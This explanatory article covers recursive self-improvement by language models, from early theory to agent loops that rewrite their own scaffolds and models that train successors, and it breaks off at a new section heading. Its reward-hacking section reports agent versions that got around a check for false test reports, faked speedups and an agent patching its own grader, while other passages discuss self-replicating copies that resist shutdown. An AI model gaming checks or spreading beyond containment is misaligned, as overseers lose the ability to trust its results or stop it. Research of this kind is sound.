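# Recursive self-improvement by language models: can a system asked to improve itself and pool computers with its copies do so, and can it be overseen?

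## What it means to ask a language model to improve itself

In recursive self-improvement, an artificial intelligence (AI) system produces a better version of itself, and that version, being better at the work, produces the next. The idea was mostly theoretical for decades, but it became a practical matter in the 2020s, when language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, became good at writing software, including the software that engineers use to build language models.

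In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, predicted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that by the end of 2028 a person would more likely than not be able to tell an AI system "Make a better version of yourself" and have it do so without further help. In *Import AI 455*, a newsletter essay from the same week, Clark (2026) put the chance at 60% or more. Clark did not expect this in 2026, but thought that a small model might train its own successor from start to finish within a year or two.

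Clark's request is the beginning of a longer plan, which has four steps:

1. Someone asks a language model to build a better version of itself.
2. A test compares the new version with the old one, and the better one stays.
3. Many copies on many machines share the work, and all of them adopt the upgrade.
4. The group obtains more computers, and the work starts again on a larger scale.

Much depends on who carries out the plan. A customer with access to a public model can send it text and write programs that use it. The company that developed the model also has the model itself and the data centers to train a new one. AI systems might also run autonomously without human knowledge or permission, which researchers call a rogue deployment.

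### The parts of the system

An online shop might use a language model to repair faults in its website. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function, that has learned to predict text. Given a fault report and the faulty code, it predicts a plausible continuation, which is often a repair. The quality of the prediction depends on the model's weights, the many billions of numbers inside the network.

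Training sets the weights. The developer runs enormous amounts of text through the network and adjusts the weights slightly each time to improve its predictions. Later rounds of training reward particular results, such as code that passes its tests. Inference comes afterwards, when the shop sends in a fault report and the finished model produces an answer. Inference doesn't change the weights, so the model is the same after a thousand repairs as it was before the first. Both stages use compute, or processing capacity, which engineers measure in operations, chips or chip-hours. Training a leading model occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, while a single repair needs a tiny fraction of that.

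On its own, the model only produces text. To let it act, the shop runs it inside an ordinary program called a scaffold (many papers call it a "harness"). The scaffold sends the model its instructions, or prompt, and a list of tools. When the output contains a command to open a file or run a test, the scaffold executes the command, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. The scaffold may also store notes from earlier jobs as a memory. A model that runs in such a loop over many steps is an agent. The shop might start twenty of these loops at once, each for a different fault, using twenty instances, or copies, of one model. The instances share the same weights, but what one reads is not available to the others unless the scaffold passes it on.

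### What "itself" can name

Suppose that the shop's owner now types "improve yourself". The instruction has at least three readings.

"Itself" can refer to the model's weights. The agent would then have to prepare data and run a training job to produce a successor, a model with new weights. The shop mostly can't do this with a commercial model, because the weights stay on the developer's machines, although some developers sell a limited form of further training. With an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, the shop could try it if it had the chips.

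"Itself" can refer to the agent's scaffold. The agent might rewrite its own prompt, build a tool that searches the shop's error logs, or change how it stores its notes. These changes take little compute, and a person can read the new text and compare it with the old. *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a current system that rewrites its instructions while the model and the evaluator stay fixed. The evaluator is the test or judge that determines which changes to keep. The gains have a limit somewhere, because the same model still produces all the output.

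It can also refer to the whole group of copies. The shop, or the agents, might add instances, divide the faults among them more sensibly and pass a useful trick from one to all. The group could then repair more faults in a day even if no single copy had become better at repairing them. A group's boundaries are also less clear than a file's. The group might or might not include an instance on a rented machine, or the employee who approves the repairs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) draws the boundary very wide, around a research system made up of agents, people, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure. Such a system could improve recursively without any single program rewriting itself.

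In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) objected that people who use the phrase have not settled what the "self" is. Salvaggio pointed out that current agents run as multiple instances of the same training, and argued that recursion needs varied input. Without it, a closed loop would amplify whatever was already there until it turned to noise, like a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker.

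The objection that "itself" is vague is weak when the word means the weights or the scaffold, because one can point to the file that changed. The objection does apply when the word means a group of copies. Instances with the same weights probably share many blind spots, so agreement among twenty of them is weaker evidence that a repair is correct than agreement among twenty programmers. The instances can still have different contexts and tools, but only experiments can show how much variety that adds.

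Salvaggio also pointed out that something has to generate the signal by which a loop recognizes an improvement. Whether the "self" is the weights, a scaffold or a group, it needs an evaluator, and it matters a great deal whether the evaluator is part of the "self" that may change. If the shop's agent can edit the tests used to judge its repairs, it can raise its score by making the tests easier. That would be reward hacking, which means scoring well on an evaluator without doing what its designers wanted to measure.

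### One improvement or a chain of them

An agent that speeds up the shop's checkout page has improved the page but not itself. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) defines an agent as a model, with its weights, inside a harness. The agent develops output code for a given task, and whatever rewrites the harness is a "meta-harness". In what the paper calls autoresearch, an agent works on the code for a single problem, so only that code improves and "the agent ends the run as it started". If a meta-harness rewrites the harness, the agent improves and keeps the improvement on the next task. But a fixed meta-harness is no better at rewriting after the hundredth round than after the first. Full recursive self-improvement requires the meta-harness to be part of the system and to improve as well. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) makes nearly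 the same division, between improving one task, improving a system lastingly and improving recursively, and adds the separate question of whether people or the system drive each change.

An invented example shows why the distinction matters. Suppose a new version takes ten days to build. With a fixed procedure, the tenth new version is ready on day 100. If each version does the same work in a fifth less time than the one before it, the tenth is ready on about day 45. But if each improvement also takes 25% more work to find than the last, the two effects cancel and the tenth is ready on day 100 again, so a loop can be recursive in the strict sense without accelerating. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) leaves both outcomes open for real systems. Self-improvement might fizzle out because feedback and evaluation can't keep up, or the resources needed to sustain it might grow explosively.

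Companies use the term "recursive self-improvement" inconsistently. Some apply it whenever AI feeds into the making of a model, and others only when the process is fully autonomous, according to *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the reporters that people have long done the former, using one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Clark, reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. They wrote that Anthropic had not reached that point. A company's announcement that it has "achieved" recursive self-improvement is hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

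### How much of the loop people still run

Thirty-five Chinese researchers, some of them from the technology company ByteDance, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab, proposed a finer scale in September 2026, in a paper with the title *The Last AI Built by Humans*. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) gives its levels as follows:

- Level 1: people design an upgrade and the AI carries it out.
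- Level 2: the AI diagnoses its own weak spots and selects a way to fix them.
- Levels 3 and 4: the AI also takes over choices about what the model learns next and how it adapts once it is in use.
- Level 5: the AI can redesign the improvement process itself.

The shop's owner, who asked for an improvement without naming one, was asking for at least Level 2.

The researchers sorted 491 existing papers onto this ladder. They put 75.4% of them, about 370, at Levels 1 and 2, and 5.9%, or 29, at Level 5. These shares show where research effort has gone but reveal little about how well the methods work. Sustained gains over several generations of models remain an open problem even for the Level 5 work. The researchers regard coding as the clearest route to the higher levels because software tests give immediate feedback, whereas feedback in robotics or medicine is slow and expensive.

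Even at Level 5, the roadmap allows people to set the objectives, protect the evaluations, grant access to resources and veto a release. In the four-step plan, a Level 5 system could do all the building in step one while people kept control of the test in step two and the computers in step four. The levels measure control over the process of improvement, not how fast it runs or how dangerous the results are.

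In the summer of 2026, Yang, an expert cited by Der Spiegel (2026), said that a truly self-learning system would break a single instruction down into smaller tasks by itself, whereas people still chose which part of the code to improve. Favaro and Clark described a similar gap at Anthropic, whose model Claude could match skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but lagged well behind them in choosing what to work on. That gap may be closing. According to ABC News, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced in September an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated "researcher" by March 2028.

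### Where the idea comes from

The mathematician Irving John Good made the classic argument for an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, in a passage that Salvaggio quotes. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and an explosion would follow. That last step is weak because Good's reasoning leaves out how much better each design would be and how long it would take. As the ten-day example shows, the conclusion depends on both. Good also started from a machine that already surpassed everyone, a much stronger assumption than someone makes by asking a present-day model to improve itself.

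In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the strictest form of self-improvement, the Gödel machine. It is a design for a program that contains a formal description of its own code, its hardware and the goal it should maximize. One part of the program does the ordinary work while another searches for a proof that a particular rewrite would bring a higher expected score than carrying on unchanged. If it finds one, the program makes the rewrite. The program can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs.

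Requiring proof that a change will help prevents the machine from adopting it merely because it did well on a test, but may also block almost every change. *From AGI to ASI* notes that the machine would need complete knowledge of itself, and that Gödel's incompleteness theorems limit what it can prove. Any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so a rewrite could be helpful without the machine ever being able to show it. With language models, nobody knows how to even state precisely, let alone prove, that a given change to billions of weights will produce better repairs. Builders of current systems use tests instead, and accept that a test can be wrong.

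Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, introduced the term "seed AI" in the early 2000s for a system that starts with modest abilities and becomes more capable by improving itself. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), he defined recursive self-improvement within that framework as self-improvement that increases the system's ability to improve, not just its performance on a task.

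Something close to Clark's request first reached the public in the spring of 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4. Auto-GPT, by the developer Toran Bruce Richards, and BabyAGI, by the investor Yohei Nakajima, ran a model in a loop in which it wrote its own next prompt. A user typed a goal, and the model split it into tasks, worked on one, and revised the list based on the result. Auto-GPT could also search the web, write and run code, and start further instances. The programs completed some small jobs, such as market research and simple scripts, but many users found that the agents got stuck repeating steps, lost track of the goal or ran up bills while accomplishing little. Neither program changed the weights of the model it used or set off a lasting series of improvements. Later agents used much more developed versions of the scaffold.

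### Three concerns

If a person has to approve every rewrite before it takes effect, a language model may produce rewrites faster than the person can read them. Anthropic reported that human review had already become a bottleneck as Claude wrote more of the company's code. When this happens, the system's owner can slow the agents down, read less carefully or have another model do the review. Anthropic has added an automated reviewer, which catches some faults that its engineers miss. But a reviewer with the same weights as the model that wrote the code may also have the same weaknesses, and the reviewer itself needs to be checked.

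Testing one version may also reveal little about the next. If the shop tests its agent on Monday and the agent rewrites its scaffold on Tuesday, Monday's result is only indirect evidence about how it will behave on Wednesday. Clark illustrated the problem with a hypothetical method of alignment (the effort to make a system act as its developers intend) that is 99.9% accurate in each generation. After n generations its accuracy is 0.999 to the power n, or about 95% after 50 generations and 61% after 500. The calculation assumes that errors accumulate and nobody corrects them, so the figures would be better with regular repairs and worse if one fault made later faults more likely. In the Anthropic essay, Favaro and Clark wrote that models might discover better methods of alignment than people have, or that the rare misbehavior of present models might become more frequent and harder to understand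 as they build their successors.

A system that has spread to many machines is also hard to stop. The shop can end its experiment by switching off one computer. After steps three and four of the plan, the same weights might sit on machines in several countries, under several owners, and one remaining copy of the file would be enough to restart the others. Self-replication, in which a model causes working copies of itself to run on further machines, could leave people unsure how many machines to switch off. Even withdrawing a faulty upgrade would mean reaching every copy that had adopted it. Engineers try to prevent this through containment, which limits a system's access to networks, accounts, machines, money and its own weights. A developer that keeps all its copies in its own data centers can set these limits and cut the power if they fail. If a rogue deployment were running on other people's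 machines, someone would first have to find the copies.

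## Rewriting the program around an unchanged model

A shop that rents a commercial model can still change the scaffold, which consists of ordinary files on the shop's own computer. An agent that can repair the shop's website can also edit those files. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes changing the scaffold as typically faster than updating the model and easier to reverse. If a new prompt makes the repairs worse, the shop can restore the previous file. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) says that "recursive self-improvement" in work on software agents now refers to loops of this kind, which improve something outside a "frozen" model, one whose weights don't change.

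### Propose, test, keep, repeat

The published systems share a basic loop:

1. A model reads the agent's source code, along with records of tasks that the agent failed, and proposes a change.
2. The agent writes the change into a copy of its code.
3. The new copy attempts a set of test tasks.
4. An evaluator keeps or discards the copy, mainly on the basis of its score.
5. The next round starts from a copy that the evaluator kept.

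In the shop, the records might show that the agent often damages a page because its editing tool can only replace whole files. The model proposes a tool that replaces a single line. The new version of the agent then tries to repair 50 old faults whose correct repairs are known. If it repairs 25 of them and the old version repaired 20, the new tool stays.

Programs that rewrite parts of themselves are older than language models. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's Eurisko stored its own problem-solving rules of thumb as data that it could rewrite and test. Ren and colleagues point out that its success depended heavily on the user, who had to interpret the output and remove unproductive rules. In the modern loop, an automatic test does this instead, and testing accounts for most of the cost. Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026), in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, paid about 12 cents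 for a model to write one change and about $6 to test the result on 50 programming tasks.

### Early systems

The Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), which Eric Zelikman and colleagues first released in 2023, began with a short "improver" program that prompted GPT-4 for better versions of a piece of code and returned the best one. The researchers then ran the improver on its own code and scored each new improver by the quality of the programs it produced. GPT-4 came up with several well-known search methods, including simulated annealing and genetic algorithms. With the weaker GPT-3.5, the improvers got worse on average, an early sign that the loop needs a sufficiently capable model.

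In 2025, Maxime Robeyns, Martin Szummer and Laurence Aitchison built the Self-Improving Coding Agent, which solved programming tasks and also edited its own code, so it needed no separate improver. The best version so far made each new edit. The agent's score rose from 17% to 53% on a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real faults in open-source Python projects. In each task, the agent gets a project and a description of the fault, and its repair must pass tests it hasn't seen.

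### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A month later, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) described a system in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that replaced the proofs of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine with benchmark scores and, borrowing from evolution, kept many lineages alive. The rise in its SWE-bench scores shows in detail how such a loop works.

The starting agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, a command line and an editor that could only show or overwrite entire files. It solved 20% of the tasks. In each round, OpenAI's o1 model read the log of a failed task and suggested one general improvement, which the agent wrote into its own code. The new version attempted 10 tasks to show that it still worked, then another 50. If it solved more than 40% and ranked among the top two, it attempted 140 more. After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50%. The run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000.

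Any engineer who builds such agents would recognize most of the useful changes. The editor could now show selected lines and replace a short piece of text. The agent now made several attempts at a task, took earlier attempts into account when writing later ones, and had a model select the best. The resulting agent performed about as well as the best open-source agent whose score the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced, but worse than the leading commercial agents.

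Every version that could still edit code went into an archive, even if it scored worse than its parent. To choose the parent of the next version, the system gave each one a weight of

1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n),

where *a* is the share of tasks it solved and *n* is the number of working offspring it already had. A version that solved 50% and had four offspring would have a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solved only 40% but had no offspring would have a weight of about 0.27, so the system would choose it nearly three times as often. This helped in practice, because the ancestors of the final agent include two versions that scored below their own parents.

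Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with parts of it disabled. They did the same on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages, where OpenAI's o3-mini solved the tasks:

| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
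| Always builds on the best version so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |

The row in which the system always builds on the best version re-creates the approach of the Self-Improving Coding Agent. The row in which the starting agent makes every edit matters most for recursion, because the improver stayed the same for all 80 rounds. The score still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system. On SWE-bench, then, most of the gain came from ordinary search, and at most 11 points came from changes to the improver.

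### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine couldn't edit the step that turned a failure into a suggestion, which its designers had written. They also relied on the idea that an agent that gets better at coding should get better at editing its own code. This wouldn't apply to an unrelated skill such as writing poetry.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to remove both limits. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites the program. Since the meta agent is part of the program, it can also rewrite itself. The designers still controlled the tests and the rule for choosing parents.

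The extra freedom brought no advantage in coding. With the same model settings and 80 rounds as before, the hyperagents rose from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine had risen from 14.2% to 30.7%. The extra freedom did help in other fields. Over 100 rounds, the hyperagents learned to predict whether conferences had accepted research papers, reaching 71% accuracy on new papers, while the unmodified Darwin Gödel Machine typically stayed at zero. They also learned to design reward functions, the formulas used to score a simulated robot's behavior, and raised their score from 0.060 to 0.372.

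These gains look larger than they are. The starting agent scored zero on paper review because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the improvement was learning to format them correctly. When the researchers adapted the Darwin Gödel Machine to the new tasks by hand, it reached 59% and 0.348, and the hyperagents' lead over that version wasn't statistically significant. The hyperagents roughly matched what the researchers could do by hand, which is still useful if nobody has time to adapt the system to every new task.

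### AIDE²

In July 2026, the startup Weco AI announced a system that rewrites an agent for AI research. The September paper, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), describes two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent running on Gemini 3 Flash has a fixed budget to try to improve a piece of code, such as a program that trains a small model. In the outer loop, another agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, rewrites the research agent.

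In the inner loop, the research agent sees a public score for each attempt. The outer loop grades the agent by its average score on private data it never sees, and keeps a rewrite only if the grade beats the best so far. Every version has the same budget, so a better grade can't come from a larger one.

The system ran for eight days without human help and proposed 99 rewrites, of which it kept seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The commercial agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. Two more runs also produced gains, though the system kept only two rewrites in one and four in the other.

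The starting agent nearly always continued from its highest-scoring attempt, and it reread the full history of the run before writing each new attempt. The final version divided its effort among five strategies, from conservative edits to aggressive rewrites, and read a short summary of recent attempts. By the end of a run, its prompts were typically 7 to 50 times shorter than the starting agent's, depending on the benchmark, which can leave money for more attempts on a fixed budget. The outer loop also tried having several model calls vote on an answer, but never kept this change because the extra calls used money that could have gone to more search.

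### Whether the gains carry over

A scaffold that has improved only on its own test tasks is of little use to anyone else. Most of the evidence suggests that the gains carry over to other models and tasks. When Zhang and colleagues ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the scaffold that had evolved on SWE-bench, the model solved 59.5% of the tasks, compared with 19.0% in the starting scaffold. With o3-mini, the score rose from 23.0% to 33.0%. The evolved scaffold also doubled the score on Polyglot, a benchmark not used in its evolution, from 14.2% to 28.9%.

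The scaffold that evolved on Polyglot transferred less well to other models. It had more than doubled o3-mini's score, but it raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet only from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 35.6% to 36.8%. On a benchmark of 225 tasks, each gain amounts to about three tasks. The paper presents these gains as evidence that the improvements generalize, but they are small enough to be due to chance. Perhaps the changes mostly made up for weaknesses of o3-mini that the Claude models didn't share.

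Srikanth and colleagues tested AIDE²'s final agent on four benchmarks that had no role in selecting it. It scored far higher than Weco's commercial agent on a set of optimization contests (1,790 points against 1,511) and on improving the core of a weather-forecasting program (0.79 against 0.40, although with only three runs each). On two benchmarks of machine-learning research, its lead was about the size of the measurement error or smaller. In the contests, Gemini 3 Flash in the final scaffold beat the much stronger Claude Fable 5 in the starting one on the same budget, so a good scaffold can sometimes make up for a weaker model.

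### Why the gains level off

Fable 5 itself gained almost nothing from the new scaffold on one of the machine-learning benchmarks. A scaffold can stop a model from wasting its abilities, for example by letting it edit one line instead of a whole file. Once the scaffold has removed most of that waste, the remaining failures come from the model's own limits, which another editing tool won't fix. Zhang and colleagues accept that the underlying model limits their system, and suggest letting the system rewrite its own training program, which would be far more expensive.

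*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues more generally that self-revision levels off if an agent always has the same possible changes to choose from, and that lasting acceleration requires new ones to keep becoming available. The paper hypothesizes that a better scaffold could let the same model build things it couldn't build before, including even better scaffolds. It proposes to test this by holding the model fixed and varying only the scaffold.

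Noise in the scores is another problem. Suppose that thirty versions of the shop's agent are equally good, each with a 30% chance of repairing any given fault, and that each attempts fifty faults. By luck alone, the best of the thirty will score about 43%. A loop that keeps the highest-scoring version will record a large improvement even though the agent is no better. The loop may then reject real improvements, because the next version has to beat a score that was partly luck. AIDE² has the same weakness. Srikanth and colleagues warn that one false acceptance can send the rest of the search in the wrong direction.

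Agents can score lower on a full benchmark than on the tasks that guided the search. In one run by Fu and colleagues, the best agent solved 38% of the 50 tasks that guided the search and 31.1% of the full benchmark. The Darwin Gödel Machine's Polyglot agent similarly dropped from 38.0% to 30.7%. Some of the drop may be due to easier tasks in the sample, and some to changes that suit those particular tasks. About a quarter of AIDE²'s rejected rewrites had beaten the current best on the public score but failed on the private one, and a loop without private data might have kept them. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* mentions another remedy, a system called RRSI that favors reusable mechanisms over ones that suit a single benchmark.

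Running more tests would reduce the noise, but the tests are the expensive part. As a cheaper signal, Fu and colleagues have a language model read the code of two versions and judge which is better. Their system combines many such judgments in a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each version a strength θ and takes the chance that version *i* beats version *j* to be θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ). The most promising versions get full testing first. Starting from the Darwin Gödel Machine's original agent, the system reached 35.1% on the full Polyglot benchmark in 30 rounds, for about $150 and in under five hours. Three repeat runs ended between 32.0% and 35.6%. Even the worst of these runs beat the earlier 30.7%, though the comparison isn't exact because a different model wrote the edits.

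### Better improvers, or only better at the task?

*What Improves, Who Drives It* points out that a rising score doesn't show that a system is recursive, because the improver may have stayed the same. To find out whether it has, researchers have to test how well later versions make improvements.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments, 32.5% of the new versions could still edit code when the starting agent made every edit, compared with 51.3% when the agents edited themselves. This gap and the 11-point difference on SWE-bench are indirect evidence that later versions were better at rewriting agents. But the comparison is between whole runs, which may have differed by luck, and nobody gave an early and a late version the same agent to improve.

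The hyperagent experiments included almost exactly that test. Zhang and colleagues took meta agents that had evolved on paper review and robot rewards, froze them, and gave them 50 attempts to produce an agent that could grade solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. The best agents typically scored 0.630, compared with zero for those produced by the original meta agent. They then transferred the two parts of the hyperagent separately. The evolved meta agent alone brought a gain of 0.620, and the evolved task agent alone only 0.100, so the skill that carried over was apparently that of improving agents.

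Some of that skill is visible in the code. The meta agents had added a program that tracked scores across versions and a memory for conclusions and plans. In one note, a meta agent recorded that the latest version accepted 94% of papers and was less accurate than an earlier one, attributed this to an overcorrection, and set out a stricter rule for the next attempt. The original meta agent kept no such notes.

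This is the best evidence so far that a loop around a frozen model can produce a better improver, but it was easy to look good on the test. The starting agent again scored zero because of the format of its answers, so fixing the format was enough to get most of the way to a respectable score. On the grading task, the evolved meta agent gave hyperagents a head start but not a clearly better final result. After 200 rounds of self-improvement, those with the evolved meta agent reached 0.640 and those that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues write that their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement.

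The word "recursive" is harder to justify for AIDE². Each accepted rewrite became the agent that the next round edited, which Srikanth and colleagues call recursive self-improvement. But Weco's commercial agent did the rewriting throughout the eight-day run, and it never changed. The run therefore does not meet the stricter definition, which requires the improver to improve too.

The researchers tested the stricter claim in what they call an ignition test. They put the best agent from the first 50 rounds in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the commercial agent over three runs of 50 rounds each. The evolved agent's final grade averaged 0.780 and the commercial agent's averaged 0.782. The evolved agent came close to its final grade after about 20 rounds and the commercial agent after about 40. This might mean that the evolved agent improved faster, but the researchers could afford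 only three runs per agent and call the result inconclusive.

The Chinese technology writer 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* ("How does AI 'teach itself'?"), describes Weco's scale of progress in self-improvement. The company claims to have reached only the level at which self-improvement is a better investment than human engineering. At the next level, the improved agent is better at making further improvements, and at the one after that, progress speeds up on a constant budget.

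### Reward hacking inside the loop

A loop that keeps whatever scores well will also keep changes that exploit a fault in the scoring, even if no version intends this. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues, who designed the Darwin Gödel Machine, tried to reduce how often the underlying model reported results of tests it had never run. According to 卡皮巴拉在硅谷, some versions raised their score by getting around the check for false reports instead of reporting truthfully. In the main experiments, the researchers inspected the logs and code changes and found no sign that agents had memorized answers, although the model that suggested improvements could see the hidden tests for the tasks it was diagnosing. A benchmark score also wouldn't reflect the loss of a safety behavior, and Zhang and colleagues warn that a loop could amplify such losses over many generations.

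Srikanth and colleagues measured reward hacking directly, on a kind of task that AIDE² had not used for selection. The agents had to speed up small programs that run on graphics chips, and saw only how fast each program ran by itself. The researchers then used the programs in training real models. They counted a result as reward hacking if the program had seemed faster by itself but lost more than half of the speedup in training, or crashed. This happened in 55% of cases with the starting agent, 32% with the final agent, and 39% with Weco's commercial agent.

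This decline is a welcome surprise because nobody had selected for it, but the test was small. Spurious speedups fell from 21 to 12 of 38 cases, which is still almost a third, and the final agent beat the commercial one by three cases. The researchers couldn't tell which rewrites were responsible. One candidate is a standing instruction in the final agent's prompts to prefer solutions that generalize, with a reminder that hidden data will decide the score.

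AIDE² also changed part of its own evaluation. The private scoring program for one task crashed on every test case if a solution failed any one of them. The final agent includes a patch that prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues present the patch as an example of good behavior, since the agent repaired a broken test it could have exploited. The repair was sensible, but the agent's code should not have been able to affect its own private grade. The repair also makes the result slightly harder to interpret, because some of the rise in the grade may have come from the repaired scoring rather than from better research.

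## Training a better successor model

Gains beyond what a scaffold can bring require new weights, which developers produce in two stages. They first pre-train a base model on an enormous amount of text. The base model can continue a text but doesn't reliably follow instructions. Post-training then turns it into a useful assistant with far less data, using example answers and rewards for good results. Most published attempts to have an AI system train a model involve post-training, because researchers can afford to repeat it.

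### Who can train a model

A developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI has the weights of its models, the data and programs that produced them, and data centers to train the next model. A customer who rents a model has none of these. When a developer sells further training as a service, it runs the job itself and keeps the resulting weights, so the customer chooses little more than the examples.

Someone with an open-weight model can change the weights directly, and the main limit is scale. Ten hours on one chip is enough to adapt a model with four billion weights to a single kind of task. If training a leading model takes 10,000 chips two months, it uses more than 14 million chip-hours, which few organizations can afford.

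An outsider can also use a closed model to train an open-weight one. Many of the public experiments do this, measuring how well a model can train another, usually much weaker, model. Even complete success would give the outsider a better small model but leave the closed model unchanged.

### What the work consists of

A new model requires data, training code, infrastructure (the chips and the software that keeps them working together), experiments to find out which changes help, and a choice of which changes to try. AI systems now contribute to all five, but very unevenly:

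| Requirement | How far AI systems do it now |
|---|---|
| Data | Models write and filter training examples, but small models that also mark their own examples have got worse after a few rounds |
| Training code | Models write most of the code at leading companies, while people direct and review the work |
| Infrastructure | Agents find faults and speed up individual programs, while people decide when to scale up |
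| Experiments | Agents run well-specified experiments from start to finish, often with some help |
| Choice of direction | People still do most of it |

### Data that a model writes for itself

In 2025, Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT had a model write its own training material. Their system, SEAL ("Self-Adapting Language Models"), gave a short passage to a model with seven billion weights. The model wrote notes on what followed from the passage, and a training job adjusted the model's weights to fit them. The model then answered questions about the passage without seeing it again. The researchers trained the model to write more notes of the kind that had led to correct answers.

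After two rounds of this, the model answered 47.0% of the questions correctly, up from 32.7% before any training and 39.7% with the notes it wrote at the start. Training it on notes by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, gave 46.3%. So a small model had learned to write training data for itself that was about as good as a large model's. But when it was trained on one passage after another, its answers about the earlier ones got worse, because each update to the weights damaged some of what previous updates had stored. Engineers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it is a serious problem for any plan that depends on many updates in a row.

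R-Zero, which Chengsong Huang and colleagues released the same year, used no outside examples at all. It started with two copies of one base model. The first copy, the Challenger, wrote mathematics problems. The other, the Solver, answered each problem several times, and its most common answer became the official one. If a share *p* of the answers agreed with the official one, the Challenger's reward was, apart from some penalties,

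1 − 2|p − ½|.

The Challenger received the full reward of 1 for a problem on which half the answers agreed, and no reward if all of them agreed. This pushed it toward problems at the edge of the Solver's ability.

Three rounds of training raised the average mathematics score of a model with four billion weights by about 6.5 points. The Solver learned from its own most common answer to each problem, and as the problems got harder over those rounds, the share of these answers that were correct fell from 79% to 63%. In longer runs, scores eventually dropped again, and they dropped sooner for smaller models.

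A loop can avoid this particular decline if something outside the model checks the answers. *What Improves, Who Drives It* describes Absolute Zero, a system in which a model invents reasoning tasks and a computer verifies them by running code. This check doesn't become less reliable over successive rounds, but it works only for tasks whose answers a program can compute.

### Code and machines

By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures quantity, not quality. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that Claude had quadrupled their output. Anthropic expects the true figure to be lower because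 developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

Figures from OpenAI need similar caution. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in mid-August the company's research organization used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor. This figure measures how long the agents ran, and an agent can run for eight hours without producing anything useful. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) nevertheless described it as more than three days of research output.

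Google DeepMind has reported a clearer measurement of a model speeding up its own training. Its AlphaEvolve system, announced in 2025, used Gemini models to propose changes to programs and kept the changes that did well in automatic tests. One of these programs multiplied large matrices during Gemini's training. AlphaEvolve's version was 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, which implies that the original program took up only about 5% of that time. Saving 1% is worth a lot of money on a run as large as Gemini's, but it would take many such savings for a successor to arrive noticeably sooner.

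Anthropic has reported much larger speedups on a much smaller task. It gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns that the result depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it should not be read as a speedup of real training. The rise from 3 to 52 shows rapid progress at this kind of work, because every model began with the same code. For code that experts have already tuned, AlphaEvolve's 1% is probably a better guide to the speedup to expect.

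In July 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol, then its leading model, had post-trained a smaller model named Luna after a short, rather vague request. An OpenAI employee explained in an update to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* that most of the configuration already existed from Sol's own post-training. Sol adapted it to the smaller model, picked the chips, started the job and checked that it ran correctly. The employee estimated that this saved two researchers perhaps two weeks. Sol did substantial engineering, and the announcement sounded close to Clark's "Make a better version of yourself", but people had devised the training method and Luna was not meant to surpass Sol.

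### A whole training project

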